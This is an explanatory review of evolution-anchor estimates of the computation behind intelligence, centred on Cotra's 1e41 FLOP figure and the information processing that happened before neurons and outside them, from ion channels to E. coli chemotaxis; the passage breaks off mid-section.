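# Computation before and outside neurons in estimates of what it took to evolve intelligence

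## What does the evolution anchor count, and what does it leave out?

Several researchers have tried to estimate how much computation evolution used to produce human intelligence, as a guide to how much an artificial intelligence of similar ability might take to build. The best-known estimate, about 1e41 FLOP, comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step on a computer, such as one multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second. The notation 1e41 means a 1 followed by 41 zeros. Nobody knows quantities of this size precisely, so researchers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 1e23 FLOP to train in 2019, more than any other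 system that year. Cotra's figure for evolution is 18 orders of magnitude larger.

Cotra's total covers only nervous systems. Life had existed for roughly three billion years before any animal had a neuron, and organisms without neurons processed information throughout that time, as they still do. Cotra mentions this gap but does not try to measure it.

### Why add up evolution's computation?

The underlying argument is older than Cotra's report. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, trace it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, writing in the 1970s, and to the philosopher David Chalmers. Moravec drew an analogy to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before people managed it. Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, human engineers can probably do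 it too, before long.

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments from the evolution of intelligence. The first is that a blind process produced intelligence, so the problem cannot be extremely hard, and capable engineers should solve it by some route. This argument doesn't require an estimate of how much computation evolution used. In the second, which is quantitative, engineers run evolutionary algorithms (programs that copy, vary and select candidate solutions) on computers fast enough to repeat the relevant work of natural selection within a human timescale. Whether such computers are in prospect depends on how much work there is to repeat, which the tallies estimate.

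Such a total is most useful as an upper bound on the computation needed to produce intelligence. Engineers may well find a method that needs less computation than evolution did, but if they had enough computing power to rerun the whole process, they would presumably get a similar result. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, accepts this argument and calls the anchor particularly forceful because of it, though he then criticises the number.

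The ceiling holds only if Earth was not extraordinarily lucky. If intelligence arises on very few planets with life, Shulman and Bostrom point out, a reliable rerun would have to simulate vast numbers of planets, which would take many orders of magnitude more computation. The engineers must also know what to search. Lin objects in *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* that nobody can yet specify a space of program designs that both contains a general intelligence and allows an efficient search, and that without one the evolutionary figure may not be an upper bound. Finally, the count must include everything a rerun would have to repeat, because a ceiling that omits any of it is too low. A best guess can tolerate an omission, since another error may offset it.

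### Cotra's calculation

Cotra set out to forecast when transformative AI, the "TAI" in her title, would arrive. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had defined the term roughly as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 techniques, and when somebody could afford that much. She drew up six hypotheses about the first question, each tied to a quantity from biology. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in computing, describes her as treating the human brain as a "proof of concept".

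Of the six anchors, the evolution anchor gives the highest estimate of the computation needed to train a transformative AI. The hypothesis is that training takes about as much computation as all animal brains performed from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. The reasoning is that human-designed architectures and training methods are only about as efficient as natural selection.

Cotra calculated the evolution anchor by multiplying a length of time by a rate of computation. Almost all animals have neurons, so she placed the first nervous systems around the time animals split from other complex life, about 6e8 years ago. That is 1.9e16 seconds, which she rounded to 1e16.

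The rate took more guesswork. Nematodes are tiny worms, and the estimates that she used put their number at 1e20 to 1e22 alive at any moment. She took 1e21. For each worm she assumed 1e4 FLOP/s, noting that the laboratory species *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. Her figure therefore allows a little over one operation per synapse per second. Together the worms perform about 1e25 FLOP/s. The world's 7e9 people, at 1e15 FLOP/s per brain, come to 7e24, which is nearly the same. But there were far fewer people for most of evolutionary history, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about level. Cotra concluded that the average ancestor was small and computed very little, and she let a steady population of nematode-like animals stand for the whole of the period:

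1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s per animal = 1e41 FLOP

All of these inputs are rough. The range for the nematode population alone spans two orders of magnitude, and Cotra wrote that she had not investigated the estimates very thoroughly. When she announced the document in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described its numbers as "very much in flux". Halving or doubling any of the inputs would hardly matter at this scale.

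The formula's omissions matter more than what it includes. It allows 1e4 FLOP/s for a worm's synapses and nothing for the worm's other cells. Cotra describes the baseline as a simulation of natural selection that begins from something very primitive, "such as a randomly-connected nerve net with dozens of cells". A simulation that starts there already has the cell, the genome, the many-celled body and the working neuron, so the formula also omits the computation needed to evolve them.

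### How much weight the figure carries

Cotra did not think the evolution anchor was the most likely of her hypotheses. The table gives the median training computation under each hypothesis and the probability she assigned to it. Three of the hypotheses start from the computing rate of the human brain and extrapolate from trends in machine learning. They differ in the "horizon", which is roughly how long a model has to act before it gets feedback on whether it acted well.

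| Hypothesis | Median training cost (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: one brain growing to adulthood | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (about 32 seconds) | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome: as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (about 9 hours) | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (about a year) | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% |
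| More than any of these | none given | 10% |

In the last two rows, she gives a 10% probability that the evolution anchor describes the requirement correctly and a separate 10% probability that even that much computation would not be enough. She thought 25% could be defensible for the second probability but did not see how anyone would defend 50%, mainly because machine learning had already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with vastly less computation than evolution had used. When she converted requirements into dates, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if the requirement exceeded the evolution anchor.

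A larger evolutionary total would have little effect on Cotra's central forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 retrospective, reports that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so removing them barely changes the output. The size of the evolutionary total therefore matters mainly to people who want an upper bound. The retrospective also judges that her median date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible, and attributes this mainly to her low estimate of how fast algorithms would improve. It gives the evolutionary total as 10^45 FLOP, whereas Cotra's own document gives 10^41.

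### The admission of an undercount

Cotra knew that her total might be too low. She discusses this briefly while deciding where to centre a probability distribution.

She placed the centre of the lifetime anchor about three orders of magnitude above the biological figure, because engineered systems seemed to learn less efficiently than a child does. For the evolution anchor, she believed that engineers could improve on natural selection by fairly straightforward means, such as using smaller populations or testing for the desired abilities with less noise. That would put the centre below 1e41, but she kept it at 1e41.

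One reason she didn't move the distribution down was that she might have underestimated evolution's computation in ways that would take time to correct. She suggested that the tally should perhaps include the evolution of the precursors to true neurons, and that for early ancestors with very few neurons, adequately simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She wrote that not moving the distribution down felt like "an easy fudge to attempt to make up for this". She also wanted to keep the report simple, and a large shift would have put the evolution anchor below the long-horizon hypothesis, which seemed to her to go against the anchor's spirit. Finally, she expected some machine-learning researchers to argue for a figure well above 1e41.

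Assuming that the reduction in computation from smarter search offsets the undercount is a reasonable way to handle an awkward detail in a long report, but it cannot support a ceiling, because neither quantity has been measured. Shulman and Bostrom, considering the same inefficiencies of natural selection, could say only that for all anyone knows the reduction might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. There is no figure for the undercount. The reduction probably covers it if simulating the DNA of a small worm takes ten times as much computation as simulating its neurons, but may not come close if it takes a trillion times as much.

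### An earlier count, by neurons

Shulman and Bostrom made their own tally eight years before Cotra, starting with insects. They assumed 1e19 insects alive at a time, each with the 1e5 neurons of a fruit fly, for a total of 1e24 neurons. They meant the neuron count per insect as a high estimate, because although a honeybee has just under a million neurons, most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. They added one order of magnitude for copepods (small aquatic crustaceans), birds, reptiles, mammals and the rest, for a total of 1e25. Before agriculture, there were fewer than 1e7 humans, who contributed under 1e18 neurons.

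The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how detailed the model is. Very simple models need about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, needs 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments need three or four orders of magnitude more than that, while models that treat whole groups of neurons as units could need two or three orders of magnitude less than the simple ones. Shulman and Bostrom then concluded that a computer would need between 1e31 and 1e44 FLOP/s to rerun a billion years of evolution in one year.

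Shulman and Bostrom's inputs reproduce the upper end of that range but not the lower end, 1e31 FLOP/s. Simulating a billion years in one year means running a billion times faster than life, so 1e25 neurons need as much computing power as 1e34 neurons would in real time. The lowest requirement they mention per neuron is 1 FLOP/s, which gives a total of 1e34 FLOP/s. Reaching 1e31 would mean using only about one operation per neuron every 17 minutes. They don't show how they got the low end. Subtracting the three orders of magnitude for grouped neurons twice would produce it, but that is a guess. The products in the next table come from multiplying the paper's inputs and do not appear in the paper itself.

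| Level of detail | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year rerun | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 1e34 to 1e35 | 3e41 to 3e42 |
| Very simple neurons | 1e3 | 1e37 | 3e44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2e6 | 1e40 | 4e47 |
| Many compartments | 1e9 to 1e10 | 1e43 to 1e44 | 4e50 to 4e51 |

The correction helps their argument. They wrote that even a century of continued growth in computing power would not close the gap between the fastest supercomputer of the day, at 1e16 FLOP/s, and what a rerun of evolution would need. At their assumed pace of one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, a century adds about 15 orders of magnitude and brings the machine to 1e31 FLOP/s. That reaches the bottom of their printed range but is a factor of 1,000 below the corrected figure of 1e34.

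The last column also allows a comparison with Cotra, who gives a total, whereas Shulman and Bostrom give a speed. Their lowest case comes to 3e41 FLOP and her figure is 1e41. The totals are close, but they come from different counts. Most of Cotra's computation takes place in nematodes, which Shulman and Bostrom do not mention in their count. Simulating each neuron in more detail can also raise the total by ten orders of magnitude, even if the number of animals stays the same. A neural tally, meaning a sum that counts only nervous systems over evolutionary history, therefore has no definite value until somebody decides how closely the simulation must follow the biology. The same problem will arise in counting computation in cells other than neurons.

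### Three things a neural tally omits

Sempere argues that the anchor leaves out the computation needed to simulate the physical environment. Neurons respond to stimuli, so a simulation of them must also simulate a world that supplies those stimuli. He compares this to training AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, where the computer has to keep track of the board as well as the player. He did not know how much computation the environment would add. His examples ranged from the video game Minecraft, which runs on roughly 5e11 FLOP/s, to an Earth-sized planet with a detailed atmosphere, which might require far more than the supercomputers of the day could provide. His reviewer Misha Yagudin suggested a rough scale on which an extra 10% would be within the model's precision, a tenfold error would be a mistake, and a factor of 1e10 would be a disaster.

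Cotra acknowledged the assumption that running the model takes far more computation than running its environment, and defended it as likely, in a passage that a reader quotes in the forum discussion of *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor"*. Another participant estimated that if the brains use 1e25 FLOP/s, adding 4e24 for the environment would hardly change the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, that would provide about 1e12 FLOP/s for each 10-by-10-metre square, roughly the power of a good graphics card. This might be enough for human-sized animals, but providing a graphics card's worth of computation for every nematode would add about seven orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom had left out both bodies and environments, and they doubted that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely copy nature. The dispute depends on how rich an environment must be for intelligence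 to evolve in it, which nobody in the discussion knew.

Anyone repeating the experiment would have to supply an environment, whereas evolution, as Shulman and Bostrom remark, had a physically realistic world "for free". The other two omissions are different because they concern information processing that living things carried out themselves. The rest of the discussion covers these two.

Pre-neural evolution runs from the origin of life to the first animals with neurons. Cotra's remark about the precursors of neurons concerns the end of this period. Non-neural computation is information processing by cells or tissues that have no neurons, at any time, including today. It takes place in bacteria, in plants, and in the gut and skin of animals with brains. Cotra's worry about simulating DNA concerns this kind of computation. The two categories overlap because all of life's computation before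 neurons was non-neural, so anyone who adds both to a tally of neural computation has to avoid counting the early period twice. Whether they should be added at all is a further question, given Shulman and Bostrom's argument that engineers can skip much of what early evolution had to produce.

The extra time before neurons would not change the total much by itself. If life in those three billion years computed at the same 1e25 FLOP/s that Cotra assigns to nervous systems, the total would rise from 1e41 to 6e41 FLOP, because the period is five times as long as her 600 million years. That increase is less than one order of magnitude and well inside her margin of error. The omission would be serious only if cells without neurons processed far more each second than all the world's nervous systems do. This may be plausible, since on the counts that Shulman and Bostrom cite, bacteria and other single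 cells without a nucleus outnumber insects by more than eleven orders of magnitude.

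## What had evolution built before the first neurons?

Most of the molecules a neuron needs were already working in other cells before neurons existed. A simulation that starts from a small nerve net, as Cotra's baseline does, therefore takes these molecules as given. Biologists work out which molecules are older than neurons by comparing animals with living organisms that have no nervous system. These comparisons show fairly clearly what evolution had built by then, but much less about how much computation it took.

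### How long life went without neurons

Westall (2025) reviews the dating of the oldest life in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution of the biosphere*. Becerra and Goldman (2024) mark out the period before the first eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Early Evolution and the Last Common Ancestor*. *Identification of 526 Conserved Metazoan Genetic Innovations* lists the groups in which many-celled bodies evolved. The table's dates for animals and neurons come from *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, a 2026 review, and from the neurobiologist Harold Zakon. Zakon gives a slightly earlier date for neurons in the University of Texas at Austin's *Sodium Channels Evolved Before Animals' Nervous Systems, Research Shows*.

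| Event | Estimated date | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Last common ancestor of all life today | 4.33 to 4.09 billion years ago | Comes from genetic comparisons; the first cells were older |
| First eukaryotes | About 2.5 billion years ago or later | A round boundary between two periods |
| Multicellular life | No single date | Evolved separately in algae, plants, fungi and animals |
| First animals | More than 600 million years ago | A minimum age |
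| First neurons | Between about 600 and 539 million years ago | Biologists disagree about whether neurons evolved once or twice |

Nobody has found a fossil of the last common ancestor, so its date comes from molecular clocks, which convert genetic differences between living species into time. Life must have begun earlier, since the clock evidence indicates that the ancestor lived in an established community of organisms. *Geochemical constraints on the Hadean environment from mineral fingerprints of prokaryotes* cites graphite trapped in zircon crystals as evidence of life 4.1 billion years ago. But Westall cautions that nonbiological processes can also influence the traces geologists use to reconstruct early organisms.

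If life began 4.1 billion years ago and neurons 600 million years ago, life went without neurons for 3.5 billion years, or 85% of its history. Someone who distrusts the molecular clocks could start instead from the first photosynthesis that released oxygen, which most of the geological evidence puts at 3.2 to 2.8 billion years ago. This starting point is late, because such photosynthesis requires an elaborate cell, but counting from 2.8 billion years ago still gives 79%. Both percentages are calculated from the published dates. If life had computed at Cotra's rate throughout, 3.5 billion years without neurons instead of 3 billion would raise the total by only about 14%.

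### Electrical signals

A neuron receives signals, sends an electrical pulse along a thin fibre and, at the far end, releases chemicals that act on another cell. The pulse depends on ions, which are electrically charged atoms. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep more of some ions inside the cell and more of others outside. Ion channels are protein pores that let particular ions back through, and voltage-gated channels open when the voltage across the membrane changes. In many animals, a small rise in voltage opens sodium channels, and sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which triggers the same process in the next stretch of membrane. When the pulse reaches the end of the fibre, voltage-gated calcium channels open, and the incoming calcium triggers the release of chemicals.

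The pumps and the simplest channels are extremely old. In his doctoral thesis, *Ion Channels and the Tree of Life*, Liebeskind (2014) points out that all organisms store energy by maintaining differences in ion concentration across their membranes. Even some viruses have genes for ion channels, which suggests to him that these proteins are almost as ancient as life. Single cells also use quick changes in these concentrations to control their movements.

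Voltage-gated sodium channels seemed more likely to be new. Biologists had supposed that they evolved from calcium channels, which they resemble, when nervous systems first appeared. The supposed advantage was that sodium pulses, unlike calcium pulses, would not interfere with the signals that cells already sent internally using calcium.

Liebeskind, Hillis and Zakon (2011) tested this account in *Evolution of sodium channels predates the origin of nervous systems in animals*. They searched the genomes of several animals, some fungi and a choanoflagellate for genes that resemble known channel genes, and built a family tree of the genes. Choanoflagellates are single-celled organisms and the closest living relatives of animals. The two groups last shared an ancestor more than 600 million years ago. In the choanoflagellate *Monosiga brevicollis*, the team found a gene that groups with the sodium-channel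 genes of animals, and this grouping held in every resampled version of the data. They also recovered the gene's RNA, the working copy that a cell makes when a gene is active. The sodium-channel family is therefore probably older than both animals and neurons.

The early channel may not have carried much sodium. A channel of this type has four sections, and one amino acid in each section largely determines which ions can pass. In the one-letter code for amino acids, calcium channels usually have the sequence EEEE or EEDD at these four positions, and the sodium channels in human nerves have DEKA. The choanoflagellate gene has DEEA, and Liebeskind notes that channels with this sequence have a higher affinity for calcium than for sodium. The channels became more selective later, and this seems to have happened twice. The ancestors of jellyfish and the ancestors of insects and vertebrates each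 gained the amino acid K, but at different positions in the pore.

*A governance of ion selectivity based on the occupancy of the "beacon" in one- and four-domain calcium and sodium channels* later reported that apusozoans, a more distant group of single-celled organisms, also have sodium channels of the old type, so the family is older than the split between choanoflagellates and animals. It also reported that nematodes have no such sodium channels. Cotra's typical animal is a nematode-like worm, and such worms account for most of the computation in her total, so neural computation as she counts it doesn't require these channels.

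Electrical pulses also occur outside neurons. *Quantitative description of ion transport via plasma membrane of yeast and small cells* describes them in algae. One marine species uses sodium and calcium, while the large charophytes use chloride and calcium. The paper also covers a sodium channel in the bacterium *Bacillus halodurans*. The channel's function is unknown, but it may help drive the motor that turns the cell's tail. According to Liebeskind, bacterial channels became selective for sodium independently of the animal ones. According to *Physiology and Evolution of Voltage-Gated Calcium Channels in Early Diverging Animal Phyla*, when the water contains too many particles, glass sponges send calcium-based pulses through fused tissue to stop the beating cells that draw water in.

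### Sending and receiving chemicals

At a synapse, the sending cell stores chemical messengers in vesicles, which are small sacs of membrane. When calcium enters the cell, the vesicles fuse with its outer membrane and release the messengers. Receptors on the receiving cell respond to them, and scaffold proteins beneath that cell's membrane hold the receptors in place and connect them to the rest of the cell's machinery.

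Many kinds of cells move material around in vesicles, so this part of the synapse has an obvious older use. Göhde, Naumann and colleagues (2021), in *Choanoflagellates and the ancestry of neurosecretory vesicles*, searched 13 species for 28 of the proteins in neurons' vesicles and found most of them in single-celled organisms. They also reconstructed the vesicles inside choanoflagellates and found them concentrated towards particular ends of the cell, somewhat as a neuron's vesicles cluster near the synapse. The contents of the choanoflagellate vesicles are less certain. *The architecture of cell differentiation in choanoflagellates and sponge choanocytes* concludes that those near the tail probably secrete material for the coating outside the cell. SNARE proteins, which neurons use to fuse vesicles with the membrane, occur at the same end of the cell.

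The ancestry of the receiving side is more mixed. *Lim homeobox genes in the Ctenophore Mnemiopsis leidyi* reports that choanoflagellates have genes for many of the scaffold proteins. Some of the messengers are also older than animals. Plants, for example, make acetylcholine, which many animals use to signal between nerve and muscle. The evidence for particular receptors has weakened. An early survey of the sponge *Amphimedon queenslandica* had listed receptors for serotonin and dopamine, but *Co-expression of synaptic genes in the sponge Amphimedon queenslandica* (2019) re-examined the genes and found that they belong to a separate group that arose within sponges. It also removed the voltage-gated potassium channels from the list.

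Sponges have no synapses, so their scaffold genes are a useful test of what these genes did originally. *A Post-Synaptic Scaffold at the Origin of the Animal Kingdom* used probes that stain the cells where a gene is active, and found five of the scaffold genes active together in one cell type of the sponge's larva, the flask cell. It concludes that flask cells may contain an early form of the scaffold. *Transcriptome profiling of the demosponge Amphimedon queenslandica reveals genome-wide events* gives a more cautious account. It tracked synaptic genes through the sponge's life and found that their activity did not rise and fall together, as it would if they built a working synapse. Genes for handling vesicles were more active in the swimming larva, which has a beating outer layer to maintain and must respond quickly to its surroundings. Because sponges have no synapses, these genes must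 have some other function in them, and the first animals may have used the genes in the same way.

### Making different kinds of cell

A neuron and a skin cell in the same animal have the same genome. They differ because different genes are active in them, controlled mainly by transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and turn genes on or off. To evolve neurons, a lineage needed both the parts that neurons use and a way to make several stable cell types in one body.

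The *Monosiga* genome, which biologists sequenced in 2008, shows how far this had developed before animals. Its roughly 9,200 genes include sequences for 78 protein domains, or reusable sections of protein, that the team found only in choanoflagellates and animals. Many of these domains help animal cells stick together or signal to each other, although *Monosiga* lives as a single cell. At least 23 of its genes contain cadherin domains, which hold the cells of an animal embryo together. A choanoflagellate may use them to attach to surfaces or interact with its surroundings.

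Much of what an animal uses to build a body was missing. The team found no receptors or signals from the WNT and TGF-β pathways, through which cells in animal embryos direct one another's development, and only a few of the transcription factors that control the layout of animal bodies. They found several domains of the Notch receptor, which also passes signals between neighbouring cells, but on separate genes. Later evolution apparently combined them into one protein.

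A gene's absence from one genome is weak evidence that it first arose in animals, because a lineage can lose genes. The 2008 team listed the POU family of transcription factors among those that appeared to be missing. In 2019, *Reconstruction of protein domain evolution using single-cell amplified genomes of uncultured choanoflagellates* added genomes from choanoflagellates that nobody can grow in the laboratory and showed that POU is older than animals. It also found that the new genes of the first animals came mainly from copying old genes and rearranging their domains.

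### Animals that came close to neurons

Single-celled relatives of animals show which parts existed before the first neurons. Sponges and placozoans, animals without neurons, show how many of those parts one cell might use together. The main method is single-cell RNA sequencing, which identifies the active genes in each of thousands of cells so that biologists can sort the cells into types.

In *Profiling cellular diversity in sponges informs animal cell type and nervous system evolution*, Musser, Schippers and colleagues applied this method to a freshwater sponge and found 18 cell types. Genes that other animals use on the sending side of a synapse were active in one type, which the team calls neuroid cells. Genes for the receiving side were active in the feeding cells, whose beating tails draw water through the sponge. Under the microscope, the neuroid cells had long extensions that touched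 and wrapped around the feeding cells' collars. The team suggests that neuroid cells send targeted signals to the feeding cells, and that an early system of this kind removed intruders and controlled feeding.

The anatomy makes this more persuasive than a gene list would be, but the team inferred the signalling from gene activity and cell contact. Quanta Magazine's *Sponge Genes Hint at the Origins of Neurons and Other Cells* points out that both sets of synaptic genes were also active in other types of cell. The division between senders and receivers is therefore less clear-cut than the summary implies. *A morphological cell atlas of the freshwater sponge Ephydatia muelleri* (Leys, Grombacher and colleagues, 2025) has since combined cell shape with gene activity in another species.

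Placozoans are closer to having neurons. These small, disc-shaped animals coordinate their movement and feeding partly through cells that secrete peptides, short chains of amino acids that act on nearby cells. *Stepwise emergence of the neuronal gene expression program in early animal evolution* (2023) compared the cells of four placozoans. It identified 14 types of peptide-secreting cell that use neuronal components, including the scaffold on the sending side of the synapse. These cells also develop from precursors whose active genes resemble those of cells that become neurons in other animals. The paper did not find the same pattern in sponges or comb jellies. It concludes that key parts of the neuronal programme evolved in cells that released chemicals to signal to their neighbours, before the neurons of jellyfish, insects and vertebrates evolved.

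These placozoan cells are not neurons, but they coordinate an animal's behaviour with much of the machinery that neurons use. The boundary between neural and non-neural computation is therefore partly a matter of definition, and an estimate that counts only neural computation, starting with the first neurons, leaves out some very similar cells.

### Comb jellies and the origin of neurons

Comb jellies, or ctenophores, have neurons and belong to one of the oldest branches of the animal family tree. Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023), in *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights on the evolution of nervous systems*, used electron microscopy to reconstruct the nerve net beneath a comb jelly's skin in three dimensions. They found that the neurons in this net are fused, with one continuous membrane around them, whereas in the standard picture of a nervous system, neurons are separate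 cells that communicate across synapses. The difference matters for estimates of evolution's computation because Cotra based her rate for a worm on its number of synapses, and a count of synapses would miss the connections inside a fused net.

Some biologists think that comb jellies evolved neurons independently. *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* supports this view with the animals' unusual synapses, their own set of peptides and their lack of several messengers that other animals use. It also argues that the fused net is more likely to be a later specialisation than an ancient trait. *Elementary nervous systems* adds that comb jelly cells with active scaffold genes show no significant activity of voltage-gated channel genes, which makes their relationship to other neurons hard to establish.

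*Mass spectrometry of short peptides reveals common features of metazoan peptidergic neurons* reaches the opposite conclusion. It identified peptides in comb jelly neurons and found that the cells use most of the genes that other animals need to process and release such peptides. This would fit a single origin for neurons that signal with peptides. The dispute is hard to settle because both sides accept that much of the underlying machinery is old. Two lineages could have inherited the same parts from cells that secreted peptides, then separately evolved neurons that used them. If neurons evolved twice, that would suggest the last step was fairly easy once the parts existed, but it would not show that the parts were easy to evolve.

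Even the simplest living nerve nets are a poor match for Cotra's "randomly-connected nerve net". *Revisiting nerve nets*, a 2026 review, describes a reconstruction of the inner nerve net of a small *Hydra*, a freshwater relative of jellyfish. The net has only 20 cells, but they belong to at least five visibly different types. The *Hydra* lineage has been evolving for as long as the human one, so its net may be more specialised than the first one was. Still, no known animal has a net of identical, randomly connected neurons, and a simulation that began with one would have to evolve the specialised types itself.

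### What does a share of old genes measure?

Biologists often summarise this kind of evidence as a share, such as the proportion of synaptic proteins with relatives in yeast. Two proteins are relatives if their genes descend from the same ancestral gene. If yeast and mice both have versions of a protein, their common ancestor probably had one too. More than half of the 28 vesicle proteins that Göhde and colleagues examined are old in this sense. According to *The molecular evolution of the vertebrate behavioural repertoire*, all the major processes on both sides of the synapse evolved in single-celled eukaryotes, and many of the proteins arose in cells without a nucleus.

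*Evolutionary expansion and anatomical specialization of synapse proteome complexity* (2008) was one of the first papers to systematically compare the proteins on the receiving side of the synapse across species. Some of these proteins have counterparts in yeast, where they regulate how the cell makes proteins and changes its structure. Animals added a good deal to this older core, as the signalling machinery became markedly more complex between yeast and animals and again between invertebrates and vertebrates.

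The exact percentage depends on factors that have little to do with the ancestor, such as later gene duplication. Two duplications of the whole genome early in vertebrate history greatly enlarged the set of synaptic proteins. Suppose a synapse uses 100 genes, 40 of which have relatives in yeast. If a later duplication doubles only the other 60, the share falls from 40% to 25%, although the ancestor's genes are the same. Better annotation can also lower the share, as it did for the sponge's receptors, and newly sequenced genomes can raise it, as they did for POU.

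A share also counts a gene as inherited even if evolution has since rearranged it. *Monosiga* has about 120 tyrosine kinase domains, which attach a chemical tag to other proteins as a signal, while baker's yeast has none. By a count of domains, animals inherited this signalling system almost complete, but they combine the domains differently. More than half of the domain pairings that involve the system's main components in *Monosiga* occur in none of the animal genomes in the 2008 study.

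Within these limits, a high share is good evidence that the lineage leading to animals had already evolved many of the proteins that a synapse requires. A simulation that starts with neurons therefore leaves out the evolution that produced those proteins.

However, the share cannot measure how much computation was done, because it counts kinds of parts. The amount also depends on how many cells there were, how long they lived and what each one did every second. Two populations with identical genes could differ a trillionfold in size. An old gene may also have had little to do with processing information. For example, it may have coded for a channel that helped turn a bacterium's tail or a protein that helped a cell stick to a rock.

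The amount of information in a genome doesn't settle the question either. The *Monosiga* genome has about 41.6 million DNA letters. Each letter is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the sequence fits in about 10 megabytes. That is the size of the design evolution had reached in one lineage. Almost any number of organisms could have lived and died while that design evolved, and the sequence doesn't record how much processing their cells did.

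## What do cells compute without neurons?

In a few cases, biologists have directly measured how much information a cell processes. The best-studied is the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which finds food by comparing the concentration of a chemical now with its concentration a few seconds ago. Other measurements cover signalling proteins in mammalian cells and genes that control one another in fly embryos. One signalling system in one cell usually handles less than a tenth of a bit per second. One bit is enough to tell two equally likely possibilities apart.

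### How a bacterium finds food

*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments. When its motors all turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run, typically for about a second. When some of the motors turn clockwise, the filaments separate and the cell tumbles, which leaves it facing a new and mostly random direction. The bacterium cannot turn towards food, but it can change how soon it tumbles. It tumbles later when the concentration of food is rising, so runs that lead towards food tend to last longer. This behaviour is called chemotaxis.

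The comparison has to be between two times because the cell is too small to compare two places. As Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, explains, random motion turns the bacterium around before it could detect a reliable difference between its front and its back. The comparison works as follows:

1. Receptor proteins in the cell's membrane bind an attractant outside the cell, such as the amino acid aspartate.
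2. Inside the cell, the receptors control CheA, a kinase, which is an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to proteins. When more attractant binds, CheA becomes less active.
3. CheA passes phosphate to a small protein called CheY, which drifts through the cell to the motors. Another protein, CheZ, removes the phosphate in about 0.3 seconds, so the amount of CheY carrying phosphate closely follows CheA's activity.
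4. CheY with phosphate binds to a motor and makes it more likely to turn clockwise. More attractant therefore leads to less active CheA, less phosphate on CheY and fewer tumbles.
5. Two slower enzymes adjust the receptors. CheR attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups, which make CheA more active, and CheB removes them. CheA also passes phosphate to CheB, which makes CheB work faster. When attractant reduces CheA's activity, CheB slows down, methyl groups accumulate and CheA gradually returns to its usual level.

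The methyl groups act as a memory. Their number lags about ten seconds behind the attractant concentration, so it reflects the recent past, while attractant binding reflects the present. CheA's activity depends on the difference between the two. At any constant concentration, methylation cancels the effect of binding and the cell tumbles at its usual rate. When the concentration rises, the cell tumbles less until methylation catches up.

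Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how strongly CheA responds to changes in concentration. In the steepest gradient they used, the concentration changed by 0.04% per micrometre. A cell swimming straight up it at 20 micrometres per second would meet a rise of 0.8% in one second, which by the team's measurements would lower CheA's activity by about 1.4% of its full range. The activity also fluctuates at random, with a standard deviation of about 9% of the range, more than six times the size of the signal. The cell's response on any single run is therefore a poor guide to the direction of the food, but the cell still makes progress because a slight bias adds up over many runs.

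### The physical limit on sensing

Some noise is unavoidable because molecules reach the cell at random. In 1977 the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell worked out how accurately a cell could measure a concentration if it did nothing but count the molecules that arrive. If it counts N molecules, the count typically varies by about √N, so the relative error is 1/√N. For a flat, round sensor, the number of arrivals depends on how fast the molecules diffuse (D), the sensor's radius (l), the concentration (c) and the counting time (T):

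relative error ≈ 1/√(4DlcT)

Counting for longer reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as long. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at a concentration of one micromolar, about 120,000 aspartate molecules per second reach the patch of receptors on an *E. coli* cell. A perfect counter would have an error of about 0.3% after one second. In the gentlest gradient of the 2021 experiments, a one-second run at 20 micrometres per second changes the concentration by 0.2%, so even a perfect counter would often be wrong about the direction after a single run.

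Berg and Purcell concluded that bacteria come close to this limit. They assumed that a cell must correctly detect the change in concentration within each run, calculated the shortest run that would allow this, and found that real runs are slightly longer. Biologists accepted the conclusion for almost 50 years, but Mattingly and colleagues reject the assumption behind it. A cell moves up the gradient on average even if many runs go the wrong way, so it doesn't need a minimum accuracy in each run.

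### How much information the bacterium acquires

The 2021 experiment was designed to measure how much information the cell acquires about the gradient. A swimming cell's movement determines which concentrations it meets, so movement and concentration would be correlated even if the cell had no working receptors. The correlation alone therefore cannot show how much information the cell acquires.

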